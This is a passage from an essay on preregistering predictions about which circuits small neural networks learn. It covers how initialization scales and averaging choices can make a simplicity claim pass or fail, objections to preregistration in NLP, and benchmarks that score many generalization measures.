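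Researchers will usually need trial networks to develop a classification method, and the two-part form of Hofman and colleagues suits this well. The researcher could register the claim, measure and scales first, develop the classification on separate seeds, and then register the final script before classifying the test networks.

### The same claim can pass or fail

The prediction registered above fails on the published results. It holds when the layers start at equal scales of 0.01, but not when only the second layer starts with larger weights. A researcher who registered only the first condition would have reported a successful prediction.

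Even when the two scales are equal, the result depends on their size. The claim fails when both are very small, and passes when both are very large and nearly every network is single-stage. In between, the favoured circuit varied with the scale.

Averaging over conditions leaves just as much room for choice. In four conditions, the number of single-stage networks is roughly 50 at very small scales, 74 at 0.01, 100 with a larger first layer and zero with a larger second layer. The average is 56, so the claim fails. Leaving out the last condition raises the average to 75, and the claim passes. Adding a fifth condition, very large equal scales, to the original four gives an average of about 65, which also passes.

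The range of scales should therefore match the claim. A prediction that training generally prefers fewer layers has to include unequal scales. If the claim is limited to one published training recipe, registering that recipe's scale is enough, but the description of the result must keep the same limit.

The most useful test conditions are those where rival explanations predict different results. If the layer that develops first determines which circuit forms, a larger second layer should produce two-stage circuits, whereas a preference for fewer layers should still produce single-stage ones. With a larger first layer, both explanations predict single-stage circuits, so finding them wouldn't favor either explanation. Even if the simplicity prediction held at every scale, it would show only that single-stage circuits are more common, not that they are common because they use fewer layers.

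Anyone registering this experiment today would have to answer the question about existing data differently, because the results are public. They would need conditions that nobody has tried. New list lengths are promising because the two-stage share neither rose nor fell steadily as the training lists got longer, so its value at a new length is hard to guess from the published ones.

### Objections

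Researchers must register a clinical trial before treating the first patient. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that NLP has no equally clear deadline. In their dialogue between two invented philosophers, one imagines Hippocrates studying soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates has one hypothesis about the heart and another about the brain, but he looks at the soldiers first and registers only the hypothesis that already seems to fit. Small networks make this temptation stronger, because a researcher can train a batch in secret, see which circuit they learn, and then register the prediction.

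Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that registration can't prevent fraud, such as registering several contradictory predictions, and argue only that openness makes fraud harder. In the dialogue, the defender of registration suggests registering before collecting data, and the sceptic replies that few NLP papers collect any. That objection is weaker for circuits, because researchers can produce new data by training new networks. New seeds alone are not enough, though, because a researcher could secretly run a pilot at a scale of 0.01 and see a majority result that would probably recur with other seeds. A better safeguard is to let a sceptic choose the scales, list length and range of numbers after the researcher has registered the claim and the measure.

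Another objection is that preregistration would discourage exploration. Nobody could have registered the discovery that networks add by rotating, because nobody knew to look for it. Defenders answer that researchers don't have to register exploratory work. But Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic worries that if registration becomes a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. This is a real drawback, though probably a small one in a field where almost nobody registers anything. Researchers can reduce it by exploring freely and registering only the follow-up, as Chen did with the mark-counting rule.

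Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the result whatever it is. Chughtai and colleagues chose to report that their expectation about S5 had failed. Under a registered report, publication would not have depended on whether their expectation was right.

A researcher can see a result, search the literature for a hypothesis that fits it, and then register that hypothesis as a prediction. For example, if an undisclosed pilot produced mostly two-stage circuits, the researcher could cite work on description length and predict that the model will learn the more accurate sorting program.

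The defender in the dialogue says that researchers who take a hypothesis from the literature should also point to the hypotheses that would have explained different results. In a simplicity registration, researchers can do this by listing the measures that predict the opposite winner and promising to report them all. Leaving out the measures that failed loses most of the evidence, as the earlier likelihood calculation showed.

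The sceptic also warns that strict rules could encourage something worse than misreporting a prediction. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect one technique to perform best, but another does. Ann writes as if she had expected this, while Bob keeps adding datasets until he has a set on which his favourite performs best. Ann's paper misdescribes its origin but reports a real result, whereas Bob's result is misleading. The defender replies that Ann could label her work exploratory. In the sorting experiment, a researcher could do what Bob did by trying initialization scales until one gave the predicted result, so the registration has to list the scales.

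Registering a prediction also doesn't make the theory behind it good. Layer count is easy to register, for example, but there is no strong argument that it should affect which circuits training produces. A registered prediction based on a measure like this could be tested fairly, but it would have little theoretical support.

### Scoring many measures at once

Researchers can test many measures on the same networks instead of each defending one. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did this for generalization in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers on two datasets, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and calculated more than 40 complexity measures for them. A good measure should give lower scores to networks with a smaller generalization gap, the difference between their performance on training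 data and on new data.

To grade a measure, they compared networks in pairs and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A measure that orders eight of ten pairs correctly scores 0.6. Pooling all the pairs can be misleading. In their networks, a measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, would have scored 0.362. When they changed one setting at a time and averaged the results, the same measure scored only 0.11.

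Many measures based on weight norms did worse than guessing, because networks with lower scores often had larger gaps. Sharpness measures did best overall, but later work found them less reliable.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. It judged each measure by its worst setting instead of its average, and none did better than chance in that setting. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) likewise found that many measures failed completely in at least one comparison. The least robust were based on the ordinary weight norm, so the norm's success in modular addition is a poor reason to expect it to succeed elsewhere.

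A competition can be a harder test than such comparisons if the organizers keep some networks hidden, because entrants can't adjust their measures to fit those networks. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited researchers to submit complexity measures that predict generalization. One entry, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), based its measure on the network's internal representations.

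These projects don't test which circuit training selects. They also use "complexity" in a way that makes success hard to interpret. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), for example, defines a complexity measure as any measurement of a network's structure that is informative about how well it generalizes. If a measurement counts as complexity because it predicts generalization, its success can't show that simple networks generalize better. Both sorting circuits also have almost perfect accuracy on lists of the training length, so there is no ordinary generalization gap to rank them by.

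A similar competition for circuits would need tasks with at least two known solutions. Each entrant would submit a program that scores the solutions and predicts which one training will produce most often. The organizers would then run the programs on tasks, network widths and initialization scales that the entrants had not seen.

The main obstacle is the small number of tasks. If 40 measures that are no better than guessing are tested on ten tasks, about two of them should predict the winner correctly at least eight times. With 30 tasks, the chance that any of the 40 would be right at least 24 times is only about 3%. Researchers have identified competing circuits in far fewer than 30 independent tasks, and counting the same task at several widths would not help much, because a measure that fails at one width is likely to fail at the next.
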